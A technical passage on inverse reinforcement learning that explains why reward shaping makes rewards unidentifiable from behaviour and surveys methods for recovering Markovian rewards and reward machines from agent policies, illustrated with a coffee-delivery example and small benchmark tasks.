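Under the original reward, the optimal Q-values in A are 8.1 for staying and 9 for leaving, and in B they are 10 for staying and 8.1 for leaving. Under all three rewards, the optimal Q-value of going to B exceeds that of going to A by 0.9 from A and by 1.9 from B. A Boltzmann-rational agent with $\alpha=1$ therefore chooses B 71% of the time from A and 87% of the time from B, whichever reward it optimises. For a maximum-entropy agent with $\lambda=1$ the figures are 67% and 84%, again the same for all three. But someone who read the columns as descriptions of what the agent values would conclude from one that it wants to stay in B, from another that it wants to arrive there, and from the third that it is only trying to avoid losses.

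The last column uses the optimal values as the potential. Ng and colleagues suggested this choice to speed up learning, as Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) recall in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*. This potential puts all the information about the future into the immediate reward, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would act optimally.

More data of the same kind cannot distinguish rewards that differ by shaping, because their likelihoods are equal and the posterior odds between them stay equal to the prior odds. A sampler shows this ambiguity as a wide spread of rewards, but a maximiser returns only one of them, and the choice depends on the starting point or on any penalty the algorithm applies to large rewards.

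Shaping preserves the policy under any transition probabilities because the shaping terms cancel within each trajectory. This cancellation requires the observer to shape with the agent's discount factor. If the agent discounts at $\gamma'$ but the observer shapes with $\gamma$, each arrival in $s'$ leaves an extra reward of $(\gamma-\gamma')\Phi(s')$. For example, with $\gamma=0.9$, $\gamma'=0.5$, $\Phi(A)=10$ and $\Phi(B)=0$, the agent gets an extra 4 for every step that ends in A, so it goes to A and stays there.

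Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further knowledge of the environment, shaping and multiplication by a positive constant are the only changes to the reward guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result to the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies.

### A potential defined over histories

The cancellation also works when $\Phi$ depends on the history $h_t$ up to step $t$, with $\gamma\Phi(h_{t+1})-\Phi(h_t)$ added to the reward. The history is already fixed when the agent chooses an action, so the potential subtracts the same $\Phi(h_t)$ from the value of every action. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this form with the sequence of visited states, and Forbes and colleagues extend it to potentials over whole trajectories and other variables.

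In the coffee building, let $\Phi$ be 1 when the agent is carrying coffee and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma=0.9$, the shaping reward is

- 0.9 for picking up a coffee,
- −0.1 for each step that begins and ends with coffee in hand,
- −1 for delivering it.

A reward machine with the nodes "empty" and "carrying" can produce these rewards, but no function of location alone can. Their discounted total is $0.9-0.09-0.81=0$ for an agent that picks up a coffee, walks back to the junction and delivers it. A maximum-entropy agent with this reward turns left half the time after every history, as an agent with no reward would. Adding the three rewards to any Markovian reward leaves the policy unchanged, in this building and in any other where the observer can define "carrying".

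A history-dependent reward can thus produce the same behaviour as a Markovian one. At most, behaviour can show that no Markovian reward yields the agent's policy at its discount factor. It can never show that the reward function itself is Markovian, because every Markovian reward has history-dependent versions with the same policy. Similarly, adding the same three terms to the delivery reward gives 0.9 for each pick-up, −0.1 for each step spent carrying, and nothing for the delivery. Noise might distinguish the delivery reward from a plain pick-up reward, as noted earlier, but not from this one.

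The argument needs an infinite horizon or a correction at the end of an episode. If the episode stops while the agent is carrying coffee, the agent keeps the 0.9 and never loses the 1, so it has a reason to turn left on its last move. Forbes and colleagues describe the standard fix, due to Grzes, which sets the potential to zero at the final step.

### When behaviour does identify a Markovian reward

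Economists found the same ambiguity in models of dynamic choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the non-identification result to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Several theorems give conditions under which extra information identifies the reward, usually up to a constant added to every reward, which does not affect behaviour over an infinite horizon.

**Two discount factors or two environments.** Cao and colleagues consider two maximum-entropy agents with the same reward whose discount factors ($\gamma$, $\tilde\gamma$) or transition probabilities ($p$, $\tilde p$) differ. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if the pair of MDPs is "value-distinguishing", which means that the equations

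$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'|s,a)\,\tilde w(s')\quad\text{for all } s,a$$

hold only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ equations in $2n$ unknowns, so the condition tends to hold when actions have varied effects.

In the two-state example, observing the agent under a second discount factor is enough to identify the reward up to a constant. The equation for staying in a state is $(1-\gamma)w(s)=(1-\tilde\gamma)\tilde w(s)$, and combining this with the equations for moving gives $w(A)=w(B)$. A second discount factor is not enough in the coffee building, because each policy gives only one number, the probability of turning left. The reward has four unknown values, for the turns left and right and the returns from the machine and the office. Ignoring the constant leaves three unknowns, which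 the two numbers from two policies cannot determine.

Cao and colleagues also ran a numerical test on a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions. A reward fitted to the exact policy at $\gamma=0.95$ reproduced that policy almost perfectly but was wrong. With a second policy at $\gamma=0.25$, the fit recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller. They warn that when the equations are close to having extra solutions, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. The theorem also assumes that each policy is optimal for its own environment. An agent trained in one building and then moved to another with its policy frozen does not satisfy this assumption.

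**Rewards that depend on the state alone.** Here one policy can be enough, and it can also rule the whole class out. Cao and colleagues show that a reward $r(s)$ exists exactly when some $v$ solves

$$\lambda\big(\log\pi(a|s)-\log\pi(a_0|s)\big)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(p(s'|s,a)-p(s'|s,a_0)\big)v(s')$$

for all $s$ and $a$, where $a_0$ is any fixed action. In the two-state example this requires the agent to choose B with the same probability from A as from B. The agent above chooses it 67% and 84% of the time, so no reward on states alone explains it.

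When such a reward exists and transitions are deterministic, the policy identifies it up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs joins them. The coffee building fails this condition because no state leads both to the junction and to another room. For example, adding 0.9 to the junction's reward and subtracting 1 from those of the machine and the office does not change the agent's behaviour.

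Kim and colleagues assume a finite horizon, a reward that does not change over time, and deterministic transitions from a single starting state. The maximum-entropy policy then always determines each trajectory's total reward, up to a constant shared by all trajectories. If the agent can also get from any state-action pair to any other, the reward of each pair is identifiable at some horizon if and only if the lengths of the possible loops have no common divisor greater than 1. The horizon must be long enough, and twice the number of steps after which the agent could be at any pair is sufficient.

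The deadline helps because the agent has fewer moves left at each step. Its last choice depends only on immediate rewards, so it reveals the differences between them. Each earlier choice also depends on the value of the moves still to come. In the coffee building, every loop through the junction has an even length, so the condition fails. Letting the agent wait at the junction adds a loop of length one, which satisfies the condition. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that a neuroscientist studying mice in a maze give the mouse the option of staying put.

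**A test in linear algebra.** Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, drop the assumption of deterministic transitions. They write the optimality conditions for a horizon of $T$ steps as linear equations,

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v_{t+1}(s')-v_t(s)=\lambda\log\pi_t(a|s),\qquad v_T=0,$$

one for each time, action and state that the agent can reach at that time. The unknowns are the reward $r$ and the values $v_t$. If the equations have no solution, no unchanging Markovian reward explains the policy. If the rewards that solve them differ only by a constant, the reward is identifiable, and the observer can check this in polynomial time.

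The unsolvable case helps answer the earlier objection that an agent with a deadline may act differently in the same state. In the coffee building, the equations require the odds of turning left to be the same on every turn, except when a turn is the last move. Across many episodes that start without coffee, the delivery agent turns left 90% of the time on the first turn, 14% on the second and 78% on the third. A deadline combined with a Markovian reward on locations cannot produce these changes.

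Shehab and colleagues tried the identifiability test on 5-by-5 grids with a horizon of 15, where each move succeeds 90% of the time. The open grid passed, but it failed once they removed the option of staying in place. A grid where a wall forced the agent along one column at the start also failed, and there the observer could change the rewards in that column freely without changing the policy. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the distances to a burger joint and a charging station, it became identifiable in the walled grid for all four placements they tried. Because this assumption supplies the missing information, the inferred reward can be wrong if those two distances are the wrong features.

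Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly replaces one assumption with another. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a result from van der Laan and colleagues that the reward can be identified exactly, including its constant, if the observer knows a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. An action known to earn zero reward in every state is enough. Substituting this condition into Cao and colleagues' formula for the family of rewards gives one equation per state for the free function $v$, and these equations have a unique solution. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward change over time, which makes the problem far more ambiguous, and compensate by assuming that it changes rarely or depends on few features. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) encounters the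 same obstacle when another player's reward is unknown, so its goal is only a reward that approximately preserves that player's responses.

### How a wrongly Markovian fit shows itself

The fit to the coffee agent reproduces the share of left turns exactly, but its only parameter is −0.009, although the agent earns 1 for every delivery, because the agent's two opposite habits cancel out. Near-zero fitted rewards are a warning when the behaviour looks purposeful, but they are weak evidence on their own, since an agent with no preferences would also produce them.

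The average can also produce a preference that the agent does not have. Suppose the agent must fetch two coffees, one at a time, to earn each reward, and therefore repeatedly turns left, left, right. It turns left two-thirds of the time, so the fit gives left turns a reward of $0.2\ln 2\approx0.14$, which looks like a mild preference for the coffee machine. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns more generally that a learned reward can absorb the effects of whatever the recorded state leaves out.

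The problem is clear when the visits are split by where the delivery agent had just been. Of its 1,000 visits to the junction, about 511 follow a trip to the office, and it turns left on 461 of them (about 90%). The other 489 follow a trip to the machine, and it turns left on 28 (about 6%). The fitted policy predicts 49% in both groups. It also makes fewer deliveries when simulated, about 250 per 1,000 turns compared with the real agent's 461.

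These checks also help to tell whether a poor fit comes from the choice of features or from the assumption that the reward is Markovian. If the fitted policy disagrees with the observed action fractions in a state, better features can close the gap. If those fractions differ between histories that end in the same state, the histories form a distinguishing pair, and no feature of the present state and action can explain the difference.

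## Recovering a reward machine when the agent's policy is known

A distinguishing pair shows that no Markovian reward on the recorded state fits the agent, but not which history-dependent reward would. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), the journal version of the paper from which we took the term "node", builds such a reward from many distinguishing pairs. Most earlier methods needed observations of the rewards or the machine's nodes, or an oracle that could answer queries about the machine. This method needs only the agent's behaviour and the labels of the environment's states. It starts from an ideal case in which the observer knows the exact action probabilities after every history up to some length.

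### The prefix tree policy

The observer cannot see the node, but can see the sequence $\sigma$ of labels so far, which determines it. The prefix tree policy therefore gives an action distribution for each state $s$ and each label sequence $\sigma$ that can end in $s$:

$$\pi_{\text{PTP}}(a|s,\sigma)=\pi_{\text{Prod}}(a|s,\delta_u^*(u_I,\sigma)).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{Prod}}$ is the agent's policy on the product MDP, and $\delta_u^*(u_I,\sigma)$ is the node the machine reaches from its initial node after reading $\sigma$. The depth-$l$ restriction of the prefix tree policy covers only sequences of up to $l$ labels.

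In the coffee building, J stands for the junction, C for the coffee machine and O for the office. The agent starts at the junction, and the reward machine also reads the label of this starting location. Up to depth 5, the agent has a choice after these histories.

| Labels so far | Probability of turning left | Node (hidden from the observer) |
|---|---|---|
| J | 0.902 | empty |
| JOJ | 0.902 | empty |
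| JCJ | 0.058 | carrying |
| JOJOJ | 0.902 | empty |
| JCJOJ | 0.902 | empty |
| JCJCJ | 0.058 | carrying |
| JOJCJ | 0.058 | carrying |

### Turning distinguishing pairs into constraints

The equation above implies that if two label sequences lead to different behaviour in the same state, they lead to different nodes. This is the lemma that ruled out one-node machines earlier. Its converse is false, because an agent can behave identically in two different nodes.

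At depth 3 the table contains two distinguishing pairs, {J, JCJ} and {JOJ, JCJ}. At depth 5 it contains twelve, because each of the four "empty" histories forms a pair with each of the three "carrying" ones. The problem is now to find a machine that sends the two histories in each pair to different nodes.

Shehab and colleagues give this problem to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical constraints. For a machine with $n$ nodes, the variable $b_{ikj}$ is true if label $k$ moves the machine from node $i$ to node $j$. The constraints are:

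- From each node, each label leads to exactly one node.
- The two sequences in each distinguishing pair end in different nodes.
- Optionally, the machine is "non-stuttering": if a label moves the machine into a node, reading the same label again leaves it there. This suits tasks in which it does not matter how long the agent spends on each stage.

The constraint for a pair uses a matrix $B_k$ for each label $k$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the variable $b_{ikj}$. Let $e_1$ be the vector with a 1 for the initial node and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying $e_1$ by $B_k^\top$ for each label in the sequence, in order, gives a vector with a single 1, at the node where the sequence ends. The two sequences end in different nodes exactly when the 1s in their vectors are in different places.

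For the coffee agent, take $n=2$ and suppose for now that reading J never changes the node. The matrices for J then drop out, and the pair {JCJ, JOJ} requires

$$(B_C^\top e_1)\wedge(B_O^\top e_1)=\begin{bmatrix}0\\0\end{bmatrix},$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", entry by entry. Written out, $b_{1C1}$ and $b_{1O1}$ cannot both be true, and neither can $b_{1C2}$ and $b_{1O2}$. From node 1, then, the coffee machine and the office must lead to different nodes.

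Three more pairs settle the rest:

1. {J, JCJ}: the history J ends in node 1, so reading C there must lead to node 2. Reading O in node 1 must therefore lead back to node 1.
2. {JCJ, JCJOJ}: JCJ ends in node 2, so reading O there must lead to node 1.
3. {J, JCJCJ}: reading C in node 2 must not lead to node 1, so it leads to node 2.

This is the machine we began with, with "empty" as node 1 and "carrying" as node 2.

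Without the assumption about J, there are 64 ways to wire a two-node machine. Eight of them satisfy the depth-3 pairs, and two satisfy the depth-5 pairs. One of these two is the true machine. In the other, J switches the node, C always leads to node 2 and O always leads to node 1. In this building the agent is at the junction on every second step, never twice in a row, so the second machine can produce exactly the same behaviour as the true one, and further observation could not distinguish them. The non-stuttering rule excludes the second machine because a second J in a row would switch its node again.

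### Finding the fewest nodes, then the rewards

The search begins with $n=1$ node. If the solver finds no solution, the search adds a node and tries again. In the coffee building, a single distinguishing pair rules out $n=1$. The true machine satisfies every constraint, so the search will succeed by the time $n$ reaches that machine's number of nodes, which the observer assumes is at most $u_{\max}$.

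The solver returns only the reward machine's nodes and the transitions between them. To add rewards, the observer copies each history's action probabilities to the node where that history ends. Histories that share a node never conflict, because conflicting histories form a distinguishing pair and the solver sends them to different nodes. The result is an ordinary policy on the product MDP. The observer can then solve for rewards with the linear equations from the 2024 paper on identifiability, adding the restriction that the reward depends only on the node and the label.

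These rewards are ambiguous in the same way as Markovian ones. For example, the delivery reward and its shaped version, which rewards pick-ups instead of deliveries, both fit the coffee agent's policy and use the same two nodes.

Shehab and colleagues note that finding the wiring doesn't rely on the agent being optimal or on the transition probabilities. The method works for any agent whose behaviour depends on a finite memory of labels. An agent that follows the rule "start left, then go the opposite way from last time", with a few random slips, yields the same two nodes as the delivery agent. The last step also finds a reward for this agent, because $\lambda\log\pi(a|s,u)$ always works when the reward may depend on the state and action, and in this building each action leads to its own label. A small machine that fits is therefore evidence that the agent has a small memory, but it doesn't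 show that the memory serves a reward.

### Policy equivalence

Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in a given labelled environment if their optimal maximum-entropy policies induce the same prefix tree policy. The ideal observer can at best recover a reward machine up to policy-equivalence. Machines that assign the same rewards to the same label sequences are always policy-equivalent, but so are many machines that assign different ones, such as the two reward schemes for the coffee agent. For machines with one node, policy-equivalence reduces to the familiar ambiguity of Markovian rewards.

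The two machines are equivalent only in this environment. If the agent could wait at the junction, it could read J twice in a row. The machine that switches nodes on every J would then no longer correctly record whether the agent has the coffee, and the observer could distinguish it from the true machine.

### How long the histories must be

The observer cannot use histories of unlimited length, because there would be infinitely many pairs. But a machine that satisfies all pairs up to some depth might still fail on longer ones. Shehab and colleagues prove that this cannot happen once the depth reaches

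$$l=|S|\,u_{\max}^2,$$

the number of environment states times the square of the bound on nodes. Beyond that depth, further pairs never exclude another machine.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a learned machine satisfies all pairs up to depth $l$ but fails on a longer pair, $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$. The agent acts differently in some state $s^*$ after these two histories, yet the learned machine ends in the same node after both.

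1. Run the true machine and the learned machine side by side along $\sigma$. At each step, record the environment state, the true node and the learned node. There are at most $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ such triples.
2. If $\sigma$ is longer than that, some triple occurs twice. Cut out everything between the two occurrences. The rest is still a possible history, and it ends in the same triple as before.
3. Repeat until $\sigma$ has at most $l$ labels, and do the same to $\sigma'$.
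4. The shortened histories end in the same true nodes as the originals, so the agent still acts differently after them in $s^*$. They are a distinguishing pair of depth at most $l$.
5. They also end in the same learned nodes as the originals, so the learned machine sends both to one node. It fails on a pair that it was supposed to satisfy.

In the coffee building, for example, JOJCJ contains the detour JOJ, which returns the agent to J and both machines to their earlier states. Cutting the detour leaves JCJ, after which the agent behaves the same way as after JOJCJ. The theorem gives a depth of $3\times2^2=12$ for this example, although depth 5 was enough.

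From this result Shehab and colleagues conclude that the machine their algorithm returns is policy-equivalent to the true one. The proof covers the machine's transitions, but the conclusion also requires that suitable rewards exist for those transitions, and in the building with two identically labelled wings they may not. Suppose the agent there has a two-node machine that keeps track of the wing and makes the agent act differently in each. The agent's behaviour never varies within a state, so there are no distinguishing pairs and the search stops at one node, where no reward based on labels fits. The conclusion holds if rewards may depend on the state, action and next state, and Shehab and colleagues note that their procedure also applies to this more general form. Otherwise the observer has to continue the search with more nodes when the reward step fails.

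### Tests on small tasks

In the patrol task, an agent must repeatedly visit four rooms in the order A, B, C, D on a 4-by-4 grid, where it sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. The true reward machine has four nodes and gives a reward of 1 each time the agent completes the round. A second version uses a 3-by-3 grid with hallway cells between the rooms. In the stacking task, a robot must put three coloured blocks into three configurations in a given order. The algorithm received the exact policy in each case. Below, "the theorem's depth" means the product $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$.

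| Task | States | Node bound | Theorem's depth | Depth used | Distinguishing pairs | Machines found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | 7,264 | 6, all renamings of the true one |
| Patrol with hallway | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | 241,435 | renamings of the true one |
| Stacking | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | 31,656 | 2, both renamings of the true one |

The six solutions for the patrol task differ only in how they number the three non-initial nodes ($3! = 6$), so they all describe the same machine. The solver took less than a second.

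The histories were far shorter than the theorem requires because the theorem allows for the worst case, where the evidence against a wrong machine appears only after a history has passed through every possible triple. In practice the observer can list all the solutions at a given depth by running the solver repeatedly, each time excluding those already found. If all the machines on the list are policy-equivalent, the observer can stop, because the true machine must be among them. The list must be made at the full node bound, since a list made with fewer nodes might not include the true machine.

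The hallway version has fewer states, so the theorem's depth falls from 256 to 144, yet the experiment used longer histories for it. The shortest label sequence that reaches the last node is now AHBHC instead of ABC, where H is the label for a hallway. The time the agent takes to get from one stage of the task to the next is therefore a better guide than the number of states to how much history an observer needs.

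The non-stuttering rule matters mainly for speed here. Without it, the patrol task has 168,341 distinguishing pairs instead of 7,264, because histories that differ only in how long the agent stayed in a room count separately. The algorithm recovered the true machine with or without the rule, but the rule cut solving time from 7 seconds to 0.8. Most of the time saved was in writing the pairs out as constraints, and the whole procedure became orders of magnitude faster. An observer should have a reason for assuming the rule, because a task such as "stay in room A for two steps, then leave" breaks it.

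### The task with a bad state

A variant of the stacking task has two stages and a forbidden configuration. If the robot builds the first configuration and then the second without passing through the forbidden one, it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. If it passes through the forbidden one, it receives 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. The true machine has four nodes: the start, a node for the first stage, and final nodes for success and failure.

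With a bound of three nodes and histories of depth 8, the algorithm found a three-node machine that fits perfectly. In both final nodes of the true machine, the robot's actions no longer affect its reward, so a maximum-entropy agent acts uniformly at random in each. No distinguishing pair can separate the two nodes, so the solver merges them. The merged machine can produce the same policy by giving all the reward on entry to the merged node. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth about 100, so the merged machine can give 100 for reaching the second configuration and 0.2 for reaching the bad one. These rewards preserve the robot's preference for success, but the machine no longer has a separate failure node.

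With a bound of four nodes, the solver found more than 1,000 machines that fit. Shehab and colleagues take this as a sign that recovering a machine of the true size requires longer histories. Longer histories may well rule out some of these machines, but they cannot isolate the true one, because the agent acts at random in both final nodes however long the history is.

One can count some of the machines that survive at any depth:

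- Any two of the three nodes other than the initial one can serve as the final pair, which gives 3 choices.
- Two of the four labels, "first configuration" and "any other configuration", need not lead into the pair from outside. Under the non-stuttering rule, each of them can leave both final nodes where they are, send both to one, or send both to the other. That gives $3\times3$ choices.
- The labels for the second and the bad configuration also lead into the pair from the first-stage node. Each of them has at least 4 possible arrangements, counting the node where it enters.

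Multiplying these gives at least $3\times3\times3\times4\times4=432$ machines with four nodes. All of them fit the robot's behaviour at every depth, and only a few are renamings of the true one. The three-node machine summarises the evidence better, but an observer should not report it as the machine the designer wrote.

### Learning the labels as well

So far the observer has known each state's label. This is a strong assumption, because the labels already identify which features of the environment matter to the task. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) remove it in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*. Their observer knows the agent's action probabilities after each sequence of states, a function they call the history policy, and has to infer both the labels and the reward machine's transitions.

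The SAT problem gains one variable for each label and state, which is true if the state carries the label. Each state must carry exactly one. For a state $k$, the solver combines these variables with the old ones into a matrix

$$M_k=(B_1\wedge \mathbf{L}_{1k})\vee(B_2\wedge \mathbf{L}_{2k})\vee\cdots,$$

where $\mathbf{L}_{pk}$ is the variable for label $p$ on state $k$ and $\vee$ means "or". $M_k$ is simply the matrix of whichever label the state turns out to carry. Multiplying these matrices along a sequence of states gives the node where it ends, and each distinguishing pair again requires two different nodes. The same depth, $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$, is enough, by the same argument about cutting out loops.

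The difficulty is the number of histories. The patrol task has only 16 states, but at depth 9 there are 382,000 state sequences and 414 million distinguishing pairs, which take up nearly 25 GB. Even the exhaustive method used only a sample of these pairs, 5,000 for each final state. That was enough to recover the machine and the division of the grid into rooms. The solver returned 36 solutions that differ only in naming, because there are 6 ways to name the nodes and 6 ways to name the labels. The method did equally well when the rooms were shaped like Tetris pieces.

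### Choosing which histories to query

Most long histories add nothing to what the short ones have already established. The 2026 paper therefore proposes to start from a shallow depth, see which machines still fit, and ask about only those histories on which these machines disagree. The procedure, called active extension, works as follows:

1. Solve the SAT problem at a small starting depth and take a random sample of the machines that fit.
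2. For each sampled machine, choose a node at random and search for pairs of state sequences, one step longer than before, that end in the same state and that this machine sends to the chosen node.
3. For each pair, count how many of the sampled machines send its two sequences to the same node and how many send them to different nodes. The smaller count is the pair's score.
4. Query the agent's action probabilities for the highest-scoring pairs, up to a budget of 250. Add every pair after which the agent acts differently as a new constraint.
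5. Solve again with the added constraints. Stop if the remaining machines are all renamings of one another, and otherwise go back to sampling with histories one step longer.

A pair of histories gets the highest score when it splits the sample in half. In the coffee building, if the observer knows the labels, assumes the non-stuttering rule and has used histories up to depth 3, two machines still fit. They are the true machine and one in which the office never resets the node to "empty". The histories JCJOJ and JCJCJ end in different nodes of the true machine but in the same node of the other. The agent turns left 90% of the time after JCJOJ and 6% after JCJCJ, so one query rules out the other machine.

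A query can halve the candidates only if the agent acts differently after the two histories. If it acts the same, the query rules out no candidates, because an agent may behave identically in different nodes.

A longer history can shrink the set of candidates even if the true machine ends in the same node as it did after the first $l$ steps, although the paper motivates the procedure by claiming otherwise. In the coffee building without the non-stuttering rule, JCJCJ ends in "carrying", just as JCJ does, but it also excludes the machines in which a second visit to the coffee machine resets the node to "empty". The procedure does not depend on the claim, since it ranks pairs by the disagreement among candidates.

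Two experiments compared active extension with querying random pairs. In the first, a warehouse robot on a 4-by-4 grid moves between a pick-up and a drop-off cell while avoiding a danger zone. Starting from depth 3, where more than 150,000 solutions fit, active extension reached the correct answer by depth 12 in all 15 trials when it sampled 100 machines. With 50 machines, it needed depth 18. Random queries had found no useful constraints by depth 20.

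The second experiment used the patrol task and started from depth 6 with 1,152 solutions. By depth 13, 96.6% of 30 trials had narrowed these to the 36 correct ones with a sample of 200 machines, and 83.3% had done so with a sample of 100. Random queries left 378 solutions on average.

| Patrol task with unknown labels | Exhaustive, depth 9 | Active extension, depth 13 |
|---|---|---|
| State sequences stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
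| Distinguishing pairs | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Time to find the pairs | 27 s | 1,128 s |
| Time in the SAT solver | 7,159 s | 2,417 s |
| Total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

Memory use falls by a factor of about 170, but time falls only by half. Of the 3,545 seconds, the solver spent about 2,350 on the starting problem at depth 6 and only about 67 on all the later ones. When the labels were known, solving the patrol task at depth 6 took 0.8 seconds. Most of the solving time comes from not knowing the labels, and choosing queries well does not remove it.

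Active extension also requires a way to query what the agent would do after a chosen history, including histories the agent would rarely produce. This is feasible for a program that can be run from any recorded history, but not for an animal or a person whom the observer can only watch.

The paper presents the framework as a foundation, not a complete practical solution. The method needs a small discrete environment and exact action probabilities. It stops only when the remaining machines are renamings of one another, which the paper acknowledges may be stricter than necessary. On the stacking task with the bad state, a search at four nodes would never meet that condition. The paper suggests testing the remaining machines for policy equivalence instead. The method targets memory that a task requires, not memory that compensates for incomplete observation.

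### When the policy is only an estimate

An observer who has demonstrations instead of the exact policy must estimate the action probabilities. When the labels are known, the journal paper again uses the observed action fractions, counted separately for each state and history. Two such fractions almost always differ a little by chance, so treating every difference as a distinguishing pair would give the solver thousands of false constraints.

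Shehab and colleagues therefore accept a pair only if the difference is large relative to the number of visits. Add up the absolute differences between the two estimated distributions over all actions, and let $\epsilon$ be half the total. If the observer has seen the state $n_1$ times after one history and $n_2$ times after the other, the chance that either estimate is off by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $\delta_1+\delta_2$, where

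$$\delta_j=(2^{|A|}-2)\,e^{-n_j\epsilon^2/2}.$$

They accept the pair if this sum is at most a chosen threshold $\alpha$.

The coffee agent passes this test with about 24 visits after each history at $\alpha=0.001$, because its left-turn probabilities of 0.902 and 0.058 give $\epsilon=0.844$. If an agent turned left 50% of the time after one history and 60% after another, the test would need about 1,660 visits after each. Larger action sets also require more visits. With 25 actions, the test needs 50 visits after each history even if the agent never takes the same action after both. The stated probability is somewhat optimistic, because the formula treats $\epsilon$ as fixed in advance while the observer computes it from the same data.

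Some false pairs will pass any such test, and a single one can leave the solver without a solution or force it to add a node. The paper therefore uses weighted MAX-SAT, a variant in which some constraints are compulsory and the solver satisfies as many of the others as it can. The rules about valid machines stay compulsory, and the distinguishing pairs become optional. A one-node machine is then always a solution, because it may violate every pair, so the observer can no longer find the number of nodes as in the exact version, by adding them until a solution appears.

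The main test of this version used a simulated two-joint robot arm that had to touch a blue, a yellow and a red target in that order. The researchers trained the arm with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to approach whichever target was active, and switched the target each time the arm reached it. The training used no reward machine, so the arm's behaviour was history-dependent only because of this switching. They collected a million trajectories and divided the continuous states into 17.4 million discrete ones, with 25 possible actions.

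| Threshold $\alpha$ | Pairs accepted | Share that were false | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,472 | 1.90% | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1,193 | 1.67% | 4 |
| 0.00001 | 882 | 1.36% | 4 |

When the solver had to satisfy every pair, it found no machine. With weighted MAX-SAT, it found four solutions at each threshold, which were two different machines, each under two namings. Using the true machine to delete the false pairs first gave the same two machines, so the false pairs did not affect the result. The two machines could not be told apart because none of the million trajectories contained a history that separated them.

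Making the threshold a hundred times stricter cut the false pairs only from about 28 to 12 and discarded about 570 true ones. Some of the false pairs may not be due to chance. When the observer divides continuous positions and velocities into cells, two histories can bring the arm to different points in the same cell, where it acts differently for reasons unrelated to the order of the targets. More data would make such pairs look more certain.

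## Fitting a history-dependent reward to limited demonstrations

The satisfiability method needs many visits to the same state after the same history, which short demonstrations rarely provide. The alternative is to propose a complete reward machine and check how well it explains all the demonstrations together, which pools the evidence from histories that end in the same node. Methods that do this differ mainly in what the observer must supply besides the demonstrations, from a few settings to a teacher who answers questions.

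### A posterior over reward machines

Topper and colleagues extend Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method from Markovian rewards to reward machines. Each record in a demonstration is now a triple $(s_i,\lambda_i,a_i)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the sequence of labels that the agent had met when it took action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. The observer scores a candidate machine $R$ in four steps:

1. Run each $\lambda_i$ through $R$ to find the node at that moment.
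2. Build the product MDP of the environment and $R$, and compute its optimal Q-values.
3. Multiply together the Boltzmann probabilities of all the recorded actions, which gives
$$P(D|R)\propto\prod_i\frac{\exp\big(\alpha\,Q(s_i,\lambda_i,a_i,R)\big)}{\sum_a\exp\big(\alpha\,Q(s_i,\lambda_i,a,R)\big)}.$$
4. Multiply the result by the prior probability of $R$.

The observer must supply the environment's transition probabilities, the labels, the rate $\alpha$, the number of nodes, and a finite set of possible reward values.

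Suppose the observer of the coffee agent allows two nodes and the reward values 0 and 1, and sets $\alpha=5$. The delivery machine predicts more slips when the agent is empty-handed, and the pick-up machine predicts more when the agent is carrying coffee. In the 1,000 turns recorded earlier, the agent slipped 50 times when empty-handed and 28 times when carrying. The 22 extra slips make the delivery machine about 40,000 times as probable as the pick-up machine.

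The shaped version of the delivery reward produces identical behaviour, but the method excludes it because 0.9 and −0.1 are not among the allowed values. If the agent's designer had used the shaped reward, the method would still return the delivery machine with the same confidence.

### Searching the space of machines

A machine with $n$ nodes, $m$ labels and $G$ possible rewards has $nm$ transitions, each with $nG$ combinations of destination and reward, so there are $(nG)^{nm}$ machines. Three nodes, three labels and two rewards give about ten million, and scoring each one requires solving an MDP. Ramachandran and Amir average over the posterior, but there is no obvious way to average two machines with different transitions. Topper and colleagues therefore use simulated annealing to look for the single best machine. This search works like the sampler for Markovian rewards, except that it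 accepts changes for the worse less often as a temperature $T$ falls.

The first version of the method changed one entry of the machine at a time and got stuck, because improvements often require several changes at once. Moving the reward from the pick-up to the delivery, for example, requires changing two entries. The final version changes each entry with a probability that starts at one half and decays until one or two entries change per step on average.

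The choice of $\alpha$ causes another difficulty. If it is too low, machines that fit the data badly look plausible. If it is too high, even similar machines have extremely different likelihoods and the search cannot move between them. Topper and colleagues set $\alpha$ high and use the temperature to flatten the likelihood, so that the search moves from $R_1$ to $R_2$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{P(D|R_2)}{P(D|R_1)}\right)^{1/T}\frac{P(R_2)}{P(R_1)}\right).$$

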